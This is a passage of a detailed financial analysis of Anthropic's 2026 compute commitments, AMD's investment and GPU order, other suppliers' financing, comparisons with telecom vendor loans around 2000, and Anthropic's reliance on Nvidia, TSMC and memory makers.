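Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, defended suppliers investing in their customers at a conference on 3 December 2025 (Bloomberg, *Anthropic CEO Says Some Tech Firms Too Risky With AI Spending*, 2025). According to Sources' *Anthropic's AI bubble 'YOLO' warning*, he saw nothing wrong in principle with a supplier investing early and the customer paying its share as its revenue grows. He said Anthropic had made some of these deals, though "not at the same scale as some other players". He thought a company could overextend itself if it made so many that it needed $200 billion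 of revenue a year by 2027 or 2028.

Amodei had been harsher on another occasion. He called some AI deals "a little bit fishy" and said companies might be counting investments twice, according to Zuhair's *Some of These AI Deals Seem a Little Bit Fishy*. He has an obvious interest in making Anthropic look more prudent than OpenAI, but his $200 billion warning is still useful because Anthropic's own commitments have since grown enough to test against it.

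### How much AMD is paying towards the order

AMD will probably receive $20 billion to $40 billion for the 2 gigawatts of GPUs, so investing the full $5 billion would cover 13% to 25% of the price. Anthropic, or the cloud companies it rents from, would have to pay the rest. Including buildings and other equipment, the project might cost $50 billion to $100 billion, and AMD's investment would cover 5% to 10% of that.

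AMD's money is an even smaller part of what Anthropic has available. Zinner reported that Anthropic expected to keep about $117 billion from its public offering and private placement after fees. AMD's $2.5 billion is about 2% of that, and equals two weeks of Anthropic's third-quarter revenue. The seven suppliers in the placement together provided $26 billion, about 22%. Nearly all the rest came from the public offering, most of whose investors don't sell chips.

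Anthropic plans to use AMD's investment for general corporate purposes, including compute, so nobody can trace the dollars to a particular rack. A better test of whether the money goes in a circle is whether Anthropic could have afforded the racks without AMD's investment, which depends on the rest of its finances.

### Anthropic's revenue and losses

Anthropic is growing extremely fast, and its operations roughly break even. The table uses figures from Rijo (2026), *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, with the first quarter calculated from the half-year totals.

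| Quarter of 2026 | Revenue | Operating profit or loss |
|---|---|---|
| First | $4.7 billion | $1.7 billion loss |
| Second | $11.6 billion | $1.0 billion profit |
| Third | $17.0 billion | $0.6 billion loss |

The third-quarter loss included $2.0 billion of non-cash charges for a program that matches donations. Without those charges, Anthropic would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion.

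Anthropic had net losses of $80.7 billion in the first half and $23.3 billion in the third quarter. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* that most of the third-quarter loss was an accounting charge on notes that convert into shares. When Anthropic becomes more valuable, the shares it owes noteholders are worth more, and it has to record the increase as a loss even though it spends no cash. The extreme case is Amazon's notes, which have a face value of $6.2 billion but convert into shares that Cape Fear Advisors calculated were worth $152.8 billion at the IPO price.

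Anthropic had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September. Adding the $117 billion from November gives more than $260 billion, ignoring whatever it earned or spent in between. Anthropic could have bought all the AMD racks at the highest estimated price and still had over $200 billion left, though it needs much of that money for other contracts.

### Nearly $900 billion of commitments

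Published totals for Anthropic's commitments range from $518 billion to about $900 billion because they come from different dates and cover different things:

- **$518 billion.** Dina (2026), in *'We must pay Google the difference'*, gave this figure in late September, citing Reuters. It covers compute that Anthropic largely can't cancel.
- **$542 billion to $567 billion.** Forlini took this from the October prospectus. It consists of $417 billion of contracts plus $125 billion to $150 billion for capacity that starts between 2028 and 2031.
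- **$895.4 billion.** Anthropic published this total on 2 November. It includes purchase commitments and leases, some of them signed after the end of September.
- **Roughly $900 billion.** Zinner gave this rounded figure after the final prospectus came out. About $70.7 billion of it falls due in the 12 months after September.

The November total still leaves out $150 billion to $175 billion of estimated compute payments, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026). This is probably an update of the range that Forlini included. If so, the $895.4 billion should be compared with October's $417 billion, and the total including the estimated payments is now more than $1 trillion. New contracts and the inclusion of leases presumably account for most of the increase.

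Anthropic's entire order from AMD would be 2% to 4% of the $895.4 billion total, and AMD's $5 billion investment would be about 0.6%. It is unclear whether the total includes any AMD hardware.

Anthropic has more than three times the cash and credit it needs for the $70.7 billion due in the first year, but it will need to grow to make the later payments. If the other $825 billion fell due evenly over ten years, Anthropic would owe about $82 billion a year. Compute cost it 48 cents per dollar of revenue in the second quarter. At that ratio, it would need about $170 billion of revenue a year, two and a half times its third-quarter rate. That is close to the $200 billion in Amodei's warning, though some contracts run for up to 20 years, which would lower the revenue needed each year.

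### Whether Anthropic would have bought less

Anthropic's spending on other computers is the best evidence that it already wanted more hardware than it could get and didn't need AMD's encouragement to buy. In the third quarter it spent $5.0 billion on compute under short-term commitments, and it said this compute "currently costs significantly more" than capacity under its multi-year contracts. If the short-term price was 50% higher, Anthropic paid about $1.7 billion extra in three months to avoid waiting.

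AMD also did not obviously subsidize Anthropic, since it paid the same $83 per share as the public. The shares closed at $88.91 on the day of the purchase, which gave AMD a paper gain of about $180 million. Cahn's point about lower prices applies well to the OpenAI and Meta warrants, but it would apply to Anthropic only if AMD overpaid for Anthropic's shares or discounted the GPUs.

The investment may have helped AMD win business that would otherwise have gone to Nvidia, Google or Amazon. Anthropic was raising huge sums in July but hadn't yet gone public, so a promise of up to $5 billion had some value to it. If the investment did help, it increased AMD's share of Anthropic's spending without increasing the total much. This matters to AMD's investors, because AMD might have to invest again to win the next order, but it isn't evidence of false demand for AI computing.

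### Whether the sales overstate demand

AMD will record its sales to Anthropic at full price. A cautious investor could subtract AMD's whole $5 billion investment, leaving $15 billion to $35 billion in sales that Anthropic funds from elsewhere. That is probably too cautious, since AMD got shares of equal value for the half it has already paid.

Trend Reader (2026), a blog that accuses AI companies of inflating each other's accounts, suggests looking at what end customers pay. Anthropic does well on this test. According to Rijo, more than 11,900 customers each spent at least $100,000 over 12 months, and about 250 spent more than $10 million. Its net revenue retention was about 900%, meaning existing customers were spending roughly nine times as much as a year earlier.

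Some of those customers are also Anthropic's suppliers. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all use Claude, and AMD has promised to adopt it widely, so AMD will also pay Anthropic a little as a customer. If AMD spent $10,000 a year on Claude for each of 20,000 employees, the total would be $200 million, or 0.3% of Anthropic's annual revenue at its third-quarter rate. Amazon, Google and Microsoft could account for a much larger share, but Anthropic's published customer counts don't list them separately.

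Demand from paying customers today doesn't guarantee demand for hardware arriving in 2028. Kahn (2026) pointed out in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that Anthropic's customers can leave at any time, while Anthropic still has to pay for its computers. Anthropic's price cuts and contractual discounts reduced revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters.

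The shortage can also inflate orders. *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?* (2026) warns that customers may order twice when chips are scarce and cancel once supply improves. Anthropic has contracts for several kinds of chip, and AMD announced only a maximum for Anthropic's order, so the second gigawatt would be easy to drop. Over-ordering would make AMD's future sales look too high even if AMD had not invested in Anthropic.

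*Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei explains his spending caution* (Ma, 2026) quotes Amodei as warning that if growth forecasts are off by just a year, "then you go bankrupt". So far, revenue has grown faster than forecast. In December 2025 he didn't know whether Anthropic's 2026 revenue would be $20 billion or $50 billion. It will be about $50 billion if the fourth quarter only matches the third.

### How much AMD could lose twice

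AMD is exposed to Anthropic as both a supplier and a shareholder, so the last step of the argument is correct. But most of the risk comes from lost sales. Suppose Anthropic cancels the second gigawatt and its shares fall to half the IPO price. AMD would lose $10 billion to $20 billion of revenue and, if its gross margin on racks is about 50%, $5 billion to $10 billion of gross profit. It would lose $1.25 billion on its current shares, or $2.5 billion if it had already bought the full $5 billion at $83.

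AMD would face the larger loss even if it had never invested. A guarantee of Anthropic's rent would be far riskier than the shares, because guaranteeing the rent on a single gigawatt could cost up to $24 billion.

### How other suppliers fund Anthropic

AMD's funding is small compared with that of Anthropic's other suppliers. The table compares the most each supplier agreed to provide with the purchases most closely connected to that funding. Google's purchase total comes from Rijo, and the figure for rent owed to Broadcom comes from Cape Fear Advisors.

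| Supplier | Maximum funding | Related purchases | Funding as a share of purchases |
|---|---|---|---|
| AMD | $5 billion | $20–40 billion (estimate) | 13–25% |
| Google | $40 billion | $121.3 billion of cloud services | 33% |
| Broadcom | $42 billion | $125.2 billion of equipment rent | 34% |
| Nvidia and Microsoft | $15 billion | $30 billion of Microsoft's cloud | 50% |

The last row exaggerates, since Anthropic rents Nvidia GPUs from other companies too, including SpaceX.

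Broadcom's arrangement is the closest to a traditional supplier's loan. An Anthropic subsidiary leases equipment from Broadcom and can pay its quarterly rent with notes, which are promises to pay later, instead of cash. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, reports that Broadcom never hands over any cash. The notes normally carry 9% annual interest, which Broadcom adds to the debt each quarter, or 13% if issued while Anthropic is in breach of certain terms. A $1 billion note at 9% would grow to $1.56 billion after five years.

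So Broadcom could supply a large amount of equipment and go unpaid for it for years. Anthropic has good reason to avoid this now that it has so much cash, because 9% is expensive. Broadcom has taken other risks to help Anthropic buy its equipment. It announced a venture with the investment firms Apollo and Blackstone to pay for a gigawatt of computing capacity. The Information's *Inside Broadcom's Bold Move to Boost Demand for Its Chips* called the venture a risky attempt to increase sales.

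Google can make $30 billion of its funding depend on Anthropic's revenue. This guards against false demand, because Google pays less if Anthropic doesn't attract outside customers, but Anthropic could also lose the money when it needs it most. According to Zinner, Google's $10 billion purchase in November used part of this funding and left $10 billion available.

**Amazon** ties some of its funding to computing capacity, and Forlini put its potential financing at $15 billion. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* criticizes Amazon for using its own assumptions to value its Anthropic notes while also being Anthropic's main supplier. Amazon's valuation implied about $79 per share, and public investors later paid $83 in the IPO. They may all have been too optimistic, but other investors were willing to pay Amazon's price.

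Nvidia's $10 billion purchase in the placement probably fulfilled its 2025 promise to invest in Anthropic, as Cape Fear Advisors inferred. Also in 2025, Nvidia announced a plan to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI, at $10 billion per gigawatt. If a gigawatt costs $40 billion, as Cahn estimates, Nvidia would have covered a quarter of the full cost, compared with 5% to 10% for AMD's investment in Anthropic.

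That plan also shows that an announced maximum is not always a commitment. Nvidia's finance chief said in December 2025 that the two companies still had no definitive agreement. By July 2026 Reuters was reporting talks about a $30 billion investment, and in August DW described talks about guarantees of almost $250 billion for a data center project.

The same money can also appear in more than one announcement, as Amodei warned. Anthropic said its May 2026 funding round included $15 billion that large cloud companies had already promised. The purchases by Google and AMD in November likewise turned $12.5 billion of earlier promises into cash. Adding up the headline figures therefore overstates how much suppliers are giving Anthropic.

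### The telecom loans of around 2000

The standard warning about supplier financing comes from the telecom boom. In the late 1990s, equipment makers such as Lucent, Nortel and Cisco lent money to new phone and internet companies so they could buy switches and fiber-optic gear. By 2000, Lucent had roughly $8 billion in loans, promised loans and guarantees for customers, equal to about a quarter of its annual revenue.

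One of those customers was Winstar, a young company. In 1998, Lucent agreed to lend it up to $2 billion. Winstar went bankrupt in 2001. A US court later found that Lucent had pressed Winstar to buy equipment before Winstar needed it, so that Lucent could meet its revenue targets. Dozens of other telecom startups failed in those years, and Lucent's annual revenue fell from about $38 billion in 1999 to $12 billion in 2002.

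The loans failed mainly because the borrowers had too little revenue to repay them and depended on raising more money. They had also built far ahead of demand. By common estimates, less than 5% of the new long-distance fiber was in use in 2001. When investors stopped funding them, many borrowers failed at once, and the equipment makers couldn't resell used gear for anything close to what they were owed.

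Anthropic differs from Winstar in the ways that mattered most. It brings in $17 billion of revenue a quarter and uses its computers so heavily that it pays extra to get more. AMD bought shares, which Anthropic never has to repay, so AMD's investment can't push it into bankruptcy. Broadcom's notes are debt and would add to the financial pressure on Anthropic in a crisis.

Other features of the telecom boom are present. Anthropic has fixed commitments far larger than its revenue, and AMD depends on a few very large customers that could all cut back at the same time. GPUs are arguably a worse asset than fiber, since they can lose much of their value in a few years while fiber stays useful for decades. A crash is also possible even if demand is real. The BIS compares AI with the canal, railway and internet booms, in which a real breakthrough attracted more money than its returns could justify.

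AMD's $5 billion investment and $4.1 billion of existing rent guarantees equal about 17% of its expected 2026 revenue, an exposure that isn't trivial compared with Lucent's. If AMD also guaranteed $24 billion of rent for Anthropic, the share would rise to over 60%, well above Lucent's.

### The fall in AI shares in autumn 2026

AI shares fell sharply just before Anthropic's listing. The technology-heavy Nasdaq Composite dropped 5.5% on 5 November, according to The Next Web's *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months* (2026). Reuters's *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day in a year* (2026) attributed the fall partly to doubts about financing and the returns on AI spending. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Chip Stocks Just Fell More Than 10% for a Second Straight Month* (2026) reported that an index of chip companies lost a quarter of its value over October and November.

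Anthropic still sold its shares above the range it had first proposed, less than two weeks after the worst day. Investors were evidently becoming more selective but had not abandoned AI altogether. The sale gave Anthropic cash for the next few years and made it less dependent on its suppliers than it was in July. It keeps that cash even if its share price later falls.

The fall matters more for OpenAI and Meta, because a lower AMD share price makes their warrants harder to earn and weakens their reason to keep buying GPUs. Anthropic's AMD order is more vulnerable to tighter credit, because the neoclouds and data center developers that Anthropic relies on have to borrow much of what they spend. The BIS warned that credit could tighten after a sharp fall in share prices.

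## Whether the deal reduces dependence on Nvidia

The deal makes Anthropic slightly less dependent on Nvidia. Anthropic already ran much of its work on Amazon's and Google's chips, and the AMD order lowers Nvidia's share of Anthropic's largest computing contracts by only one or two percentage points. The deal will probably help Anthropic more in price negotiations with Nvidia, because AMD's GPUs are the closest substitute for Nvidia's. AMD has enough orders across the industry to become a serious competitor, but its customers have so far kept buying from Nvidia as well.

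### Supply, price and software

A company can depend on Nvidia in three ways:

- **Supply.** The company has nowhere else to get chips, so a late delivery from Nvidia holds up its own work.
- **Price.** Other suppliers exist, but none is good enough for the company to threaten to leave. Nvidia's gross margin is around 75%, compared with AMD's 56%, so it has room to charge less if a customer can make that threat.
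- **Software.** The company's programs run well only on Nvidia's GPUs, usually because its developers wrote them for CUDA.

A developer whose software runs on every chip still pays high prices if every supplier is sold out. Anthropic was in roughly this position in 2026.

### Where Anthropic gets its computing

Anthropic had to describe its biggest contracts when it went public. *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) reports that the company owes Google, Amazon and Microsoft at least $276.2 billion whether or not it uses their computers. Most of the figures in gigawatts come from an Anthropic announcement on the website of GIC, Singapore's sovereign wealth fund. The AMD dollar figure is an estimate of AMD's revenue, not a published commitment.

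| Supplier | Chips | Size | Dates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Amazon's Trainium | Up to 5 GW, at least $110.0 billion | May 2026 to April 2036 |
| Google | Google's TPUs | 5 GW together with Broadcom, at least $121.3 billion | April 2026 to July 2033 |
| Broadcom | Google's TPUs | About 3.5 GW, $125.2 billion of rent | From 2027, on five-year leases |
| Microsoft | Mainly Nvidia GPUs | At least $44.9 billion | November 2026 to mid-2033 |
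| SpaceX | Nvidia GPUs | Up to $120.5 billion | May 2026 to 2029 |
| AMD | AMD's MI455X | Up to 2 GW, perhaps $20–40 billion | First gigawatt starts in the first half of 2027 |

Broadcom's 3.5 gigawatts are probably part of the 5 gigawatts that Anthropic announced with Google and Broadcom. *Amazon, Google and Microsoft hold $269bn of Anthropic compute contracts* (Rijo, 2026) put the Broadcom leases at $161.2 billion, which may include interest or more leases. Anthropic also plans to buy more TPU capacity for 2028 to 2031, which it estimated in October would cost $125 billion to $150 billion.

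Several of Anthropic's deals with smaller suppliers are less certain. The technology analyst Nick Patience wrote in November that Anthropic could cancel a $34.9 billion contract with Lambda, a neocloud, because Lambda had missed a deadline for leasing a building. Up to $44.6 billion of capacity from Nscale, another neocloud, depended on financing it had not yet found. Anthropic has also committed about $11.6 billion over seven years to Akamai, according to Cape Fear Advisors, and it rents from CoreWeave. Forkast reports that Anthropic has a six-year, $10 billion deal with Volta Infra for 133 megawatts of Nvidia's Vera Rubin hardware in Norway.

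### How much of it runs on Nvidia

Most AI developers train and run their models mainly on Nvidia GPUs. Anthropic was an exception well before the AMD deal. It calls Amazon's cloud its "primary cloud provider and training partner", and Amazon built Project Rainier, a large cluster of its own Trainium chips, for Anthropic.

As a rough measure, the contracts in the table total $356.5 billion for Amazon's and Google's chips and $165.4 billion for Nvidia's, which is 32% of the combined amount. Adding $20 billion to $40 billion for AMD lowers Nvidia's share to between 29% and 31%. If the Lambda, Nscale and Norwegian contracts are all for Nvidia GPUs, the AMD deal lowers Nvidia's share from 42% to 39% or 40%. These percentages measure dollars, not computing work, and Anthropic may leave the SpaceX contracts long before it has spent the full amount.

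Anthropic depended on Nvidia more heavily in late 2026 than these long-term totals suggest. According to *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026), SpaceX earned $5.0 billion in the third quarter from an unnamed customer that Bloomberg identified as Anthropic. If Bloomberg is right, about half of Anthropic's $9.9 billion compute bill that quarter went to SpaceX for Nvidia GPUs.

That share could rise further before it falls. Anthropic expected SpaceX to deliver the last of the capacity in December 2026, which would bring the cost to about $3.1 billion a month, or $37 billion a year. The minimum payments to Google, Amazon and Microsoft total about $34 billion a year if spread evenly over their terms. Anthropic had spent years learning to use chips other than Nvidia's, but when it ran short of computing capacity in 2026, the large clusters it could rent quickly used Nvidia GPUs.

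### How Anthropic divides work among chips

Anthropic's prospectus describes a "proprietary orchestration layer", software that assigns each job to particular chips and a cloud provider. Forlini reported that it took "years of significant investment to build". Anthropic hasn't published how it works, but software of this kind has to track which models are installed on which machines, how busy each group of machines is, and what each type of job costs on each type of chip.

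Tom Brown, who runs Anthropic's computing, argued in the July announcement that a range of hardware lets the company "map the right workloads to the right hardware". This can help even if neither chip is better overall. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an Nvidia rack can answer 120,000 short questions an hour or handle 40,000 steps of long programming sessions. An AMD rack, which has more memory for long conversations, can answer 90,000 questions or handle 60,000 steps. One rack of each kind, with Nvidia answering the questions and AMD handling the sessions, would then do more than two racks of either kind splitting the same work.

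- **If each rack spends half its time on each job**, together they answer 105,000 questions and handle 50,000 programming steps.
- **If each rack does only what it is better at**, they answer 120,000 questions and handle 60,000 steps.

Anthropic would get 14% more of one and 20% more of the other from the same two racks. The actual gain depends on how much the chips differ and whether demand arrives in the right proportions. If users start sending mostly short questions, some AMD racks will have to process those too.

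The drawback of using several kinds of chip is that Anthropic has to write, tune and test its software for each one, and faults can appear on only one kind. In August and September 2025, Claude occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters in English answers because of a configuration error on Anthropic's TPU servers, and it sometimes chose the wrong words because of a separate fault in the TPU compiler. Adding AMD chips brings another set of kernels and compilers in which such faults can occur.

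The deal does little to reduce Anthropic's dependence on Nvidia's software, because its models already ran on Trainium and TPUs. It could matter more to developers who use only CUDA, if Anthropic's work improves AMD's ROCm software for everyone.

### Whether AMD could fill a gap

Anthropic could most easily lose a lot of computing capacity if its SpaceX contracts ended. Zinner (2026) reported in *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* that either company can cancel on 90 days' notice once the initial periods end in January and March 2027. The first agreement could therefore end by early April and the second by the end of May. SpaceX might want the GPUs back because it develops its own AI models.

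AMD's first gigawatt will probably arrive too late to replace the GPUs Anthropic gets from SpaceX, since Anthropic is unlikely to have most of it before the second half of 2027. If SpaceX gave notice in January, Anthropic might have only a few hundred megawatts of AMD hardware, or much less, when the first SpaceX agreement ended. By 2028, AMD would be a far better backup.

To serve as a backup, the AMD machines also need spare capacity, and Anthropic had little of it anywhere. In a November survey by the research firm Futurum, 62% of companies using Claude said that usage limits or capacity had slowed or blocked their work in the previous 30 days, compared with 37% for ChatGPT and 32% for Google's Gemini. Some of these limits come from the subscriptions customers chose, so the survey doesn't measure the chip shortage directly. But a company this short of capacity will fill new AMD racks with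 users immediately, and it then can't move work onto them from failed Nvidia machines without cutting off other users.

AMD's capacity is also less certain than Amazon's or Google's. According to Cape Fear Advisors, AMD's commitment to Anthropic is subject to "certain pricing, financing and other purchase and capacity terms". It is unclear whether these terms apply to the hardware, the share purchase or both. The same filing classed $213.8 billion of Anthropic's commitments as conditional or terminable, and Anthropic expected to pay nearly all of it after September 2027. AMD would still add some security, since a design fault in Nvidia's next GPU wouldn't affect AMD's racks.

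### Bargaining over price

Anthropic can get Trainium only from Amazon, and TPUs only from Google or its partners. AMD sells its GPUs on the open market, as Nvidia does, so Anthropic can buy them, rent them from a neocloud or ask several cloud companies to bid. This makes AMD a more direct alternative to Nvidia than Amazon or Google, even though Anthropic plans to spend far more on their chips.

The AMD deal gives Anthropic little bargaining power with Amazon and Google for now. Anthropic must pay the difference if it spends less than its minimum with either company, and it can leave only if the supplier seriously breaches the contract. The SpaceX agreements are much easier to leave, and Cape Fear Advisors expects Anthropic to drop them first. AMD's racks therefore compete most directly with rented Nvidia GPUs.

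Anthropic could save a lot of money by replacing the SpaceX capacity with AMD hardware. SpaceX's two data centers in Memphis had roughly 1.2 gigawatts in September. Even if SpaceX supplied Anthropic with 2 gigawatts by December, $37 billion a year would work out to almost $19 billion a year per gigawatt. A gigawatt of AMD hardware, with its building and other equipment, might cost $25 billion to $50 billion. Paying for that over five years at 10% interest, plus electricity, would cost about $7 billion to $14 billion a year.

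But much of the saving would come from signing a longer contract, not from choosing AMD. SpaceX can charge more because its GPUs were ready when Anthropic needed them and because Anthropic can leave after less than a year. The Norwegian deal for Nvidia's newest hardware works out to about $12.5 billion per gigawatt per year, which is within the range for AMD, so these figures don't show that AMD is cheaper than Nvidia on similar terms.

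Anthropic Direct, the program under which Anthropic leases capacity in dedicated data centers, should make its threat to switch suppliers more believable. Anthropic's prospectus describes a strategy of securing buildings early "while deferring larger accelerator investments". *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026) concluded that a building leased today can take whichever chips are available when it is finished. If so, Anthropic could ask AMD, Nvidia and Broadcom for offers during construction. In practice, it has to choose somewhat before completion, because the racks differ in width, weight, power and cooling.

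Cheaper chips may not lower Anthropic's computing costs when another company owns the chips. Patience pointed out that the large cloud companies own most of Anthropic's capacity, which gives them considerable influence over its costs. If competition from AMD forced Nvidia to cut prices by 10%, Microsoft would save money immediately, but Anthropic would benefit only when it next negotiated with Microsoft.

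### AMD's other big orders

AMD has announced at least 14 gigawatts of data center GPU orders. Anthropic's 2-gigawatt order is the smallest of the three that AMD measured in gigawatts.

| Customer | Announced | Size | Start |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | October 2025 | Up to 6 GW | Second half of 2026 |
| Oracle | October 2025 | 50,000 GPUs, about 0.2 GW | Third quarter of 2026 |
| Meta | February 2026 | Up to 6 GW | Second half of 2026 |
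| Microsoft | July 2026 | No figure published | First racks online by November 2026 |
| Anthropic | July 2026 | Up to 2 GW | First half of 2027 |

The 0.2-gigawatt figure for Oracle assumes full Helios racks and 20% overhead. The real total may be less than the sum of the orders, because Morningstar suspected that Microsoft's overlaps with OpenAI's and Anthropic's, and Oracle also rents computers to OpenAI.

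OpenAI and Meta both agreed to use several generations of AMD's GPUs. OpenAI's first gigawatt uses standard MI450 GPUs, according to the AMD release reprinted in Mujtaba's *AMD & OpenAI Partner Up To Deploy 6 Gigawatts*. Meta's first gigawatt uses a version that AMD customized for Meta's workloads. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said in AMD (2026) that the deal was for "efficient inference compute" and called it an important step "as we diversify our compute".

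The best argument that these orders weaken Nvidia is that each makes the next one easier. AMD promised OpenAI and Meta a share in planning its future hardware and software, and both have strong engineers who will find faults in AMD's ROCm software. Each fault AMD fixes gives smaller companies one less reason to stay with Nvidia. AMD also gets more revenue to spend on the programmers and test machines it badly needs. A buyer in 2028 could then choose AMD without employing a team of kernel specialists.

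Software developed for one customer will help others less if each customer's needs are unusual. Some of the software for Meta's customized GPU may be of little use to others, and OpenAI and Anthropic can keep their own improvements private. AMD gave OpenAI and Meta warrants for its shares, so their orders don't prove that customers would choose its GPUs at full price. Anthropic's order is somewhat better evidence, because AMD announced no warrant for it.

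### Chips that the cloud companies design

Custom chips probably threaten Nvidia more than AMD does, at least at Anthropic. Anthropic's commitments for custom chips (Trainium and TPUs) are about 9 to 18 times the estimated value of the AMD order.

A cloud company designs its own chip mainly to avoid paying Nvidia's profit margin. It can also leave out features that its own models don't need. Designing a chip takes years and a great deal of money, so it is worthwhile only for companies that will use hundreds of thousands of them. Google started in the 2010s with the TPU, and Amazon followed with Trainium. Microsoft has Maia and Meta has MTIA, though both still rely heavily on GPUs.

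Custom chips are a problem for AMD too, because several of its largest customers are developing them. If Microsoft or Meta becomes satisfied with its own chip, it may cut its AMD orders before its Nvidia orders, since more of its software already runs on Nvidia. AMD can still sell the CPUs used alongside custom chips. Kovar reported that OpenAI had chosen AMD's EPYC processors for the first systems with its own accelerator.

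AMD faces less competition from Trainium and TPUs in the market for rented GPUs. A neocloud needs chips that many different customers know how to use, and most of those customers have never written software for Trainium or a TPU.

### Nvidia's and AMD's sales

AMD's data center revenue reached a record $8.5 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up 97% from a year earlier. Server CPUs probably account for about half of that. Nvidia's data center revenue had already passed $62 billion in the quarter that ended in January 2026, with a much smaller contribution from CPUs.

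If about $4 billion of AMD's revenue came from AI hardware, AMD had at most about 6% of the two companies' combined sales, even with Nvidia's older figure. Nvidia's data center revenue had risen by about 75% in a year, and it expected total revenue of about $78 billion in the next quarter, up from $68 billion.

AMD's share should rise in 2027, but Nvidia could remain many times larger. AMD's forecasts imply about $45 billion of AI hardware sales that year. That would be about 15% of the two companies' total if Nvidia's sales stayed at the January 2026 rate, or about 11% if Nvidia sold 50% more.

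All 14 gigawatts would bring AMD $140 billion to $280 billion, at an estimated $10 billion to $20 billion per gigawatt. Nvidia would earn that much in 7 to 13 months at its January 2026 rate, while AMD's customers will take years to install their racks.

These percentages leave out custom chips because Google and Amazon mostly use theirs in-house or rent them out instead of selling them. The research group Epoch AI included custom chips when it estimated in early 2026 that Nvidia's chips made up a little over 60% of the world's AI computing capacity, with Google's and Amazon's making up much of the rest. Nvidia's share of computing capacity is therefore smaller than its share of revenue.

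### Adding AMD without dropping Nvidia

So far, AMD's customers have mostly added its GPUs to what they were already buying. Meta agreed to buy millions of Nvidia GPUs a week before announcing its AMD deal. Anthropic expanded its contracts with SpaceX during and after its negotiations with AMD. In May, SpaceX disclosed a contract worth $1.25 billion a month, or up to $45 billion in total, according to InterCapital's *Meet the Father of Claude*. Further agreements had raised the maximum to $120.5 billion by October. That increase of about $75 billion is roughly two to four times the estimated value of the AMD order.

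This is good evidence that AMD hasn't yet taken much business from Nvidia, but weaker evidence about what will happen when chips are easier to get. During a shortage, both companies sell everything they can make, and a customer that wants more computing has to buy from both. If supply catches up with demand, customers will be able to choose, and by then OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic should all have software that runs well on AMD's GPUs. A slump would show how much bargaining power they had gained, but it could also hurt AMD more than Nvidia, because customers might drop their second supplier first.

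Without the AMD deal, Anthropic might have ordered even more from Nvidia. The AMD hardware arrives in 2027 and 2028, so Anthropic could rent fewer Nvidia GPUs in those years than it otherwise would, even if its total spending on Nvidia rises.

### Nvidia's response

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, called AMD's OpenAI deal "imaginative" in a television interview in October 2025, but said he was surprised that AMD would give away 10% of the company before building the product. A month later, after reports that Meta might use Google's TPUs, Nvidia wrote on social media that it was "a generation ahead of the industry" and that its platform was the only one to run every AI model.

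Huang had a point about the price AMD paid, since the warrant became extremely valuable as AMD's shares rose. His remark about the product is now out of date because AMD has shipped the racks. The claim that Nvidia is a generation ahead is hard to defend on hardware, because the MI455X has 50% more memory than Rubin and a roughly comparable peak speed. It is more reasonable for Nvidia's software and its experience with 72-GPU racks.

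Nvidia has also invested to maintain ties with its customers. In November it bought $10 billion of Anthropic shares, twice AMD's maximum commitment. It has been a major backer of neoclouds, which mostly rent out Nvidia GPUs, but by late 2026 it was becoming more cautious. Colette Kress, then Nvidia's interim chief executive, said in November that this support would be "disciplined and selective". Patience reported that Nvidia's commitments would apply only once a neocloud had its own financing and working capacity.

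Neoclouds that can't get Nvidia's help may turn to AMD, which already guarantees the rent of some partners. But the neoclouds that Nvidia turns away are likely to be the riskiest ones. The unsecured bonds of CoreWeave, one of the largest neoclouds, already yielded around 15%, so AMD would be taking on customers that lenders considered high-risk.

### The same factories and memory

TSMC makes the AMD, Nvidia, Amazon and Google chips that Anthropic uses. All four also use high-bandwidth memory, which only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make in large quantities. When these suppliers are sold out, an order for AMD's GPUs may just divert supplies from other companies' chips.

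AMD and Nvidia only partly compete for the same chip production. TSMC makes the parts of the MI455X that do the calculations with its 2-nanometer process, while Nvidia's Rubin uses a 3-nanometer process. AMD's order can therefore add to the total supply of chips if 3-nanometer production is the main limit. AMD still needs 3-nanometer silicon for the other parts of its GPU, but less per GPU than Nvidia does.

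An MI455X uses 12 stacks of HBM, compared with eight for Nvidia's Rubin GPU. Anthropic's full order of about 470,000 GPUs needs 5.6 million stacks, enough for about 700,000 Rubin GPUs. If memory is the main limit on GPU production, AMD's design gives Anthropic more memory per GPU but means fewer GPUs can be made worldwide. AMD's newer MI450X, with eight stacks, would avoid this.

The memory shortage was already hurting AMD's PC business. The company expected industry-wide PC shipments to fall by at least 10% in 2027, after higher memory and component prices had slowed sales.

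The AMD deal does not protect Anthropic against a failure at TSMC. No other manufacturer could quickly take over the designs, because adapting a chip to another company's process requires extensive changes that usually take more than a year. TSMC is expanding in Arizona, but most of its advanced factories are in Taiwan. If an earthquake or a blockade stopped production there, Anthropic would lose most of its new chips from AMD, Nvidia, Amazon and Google at the same time.
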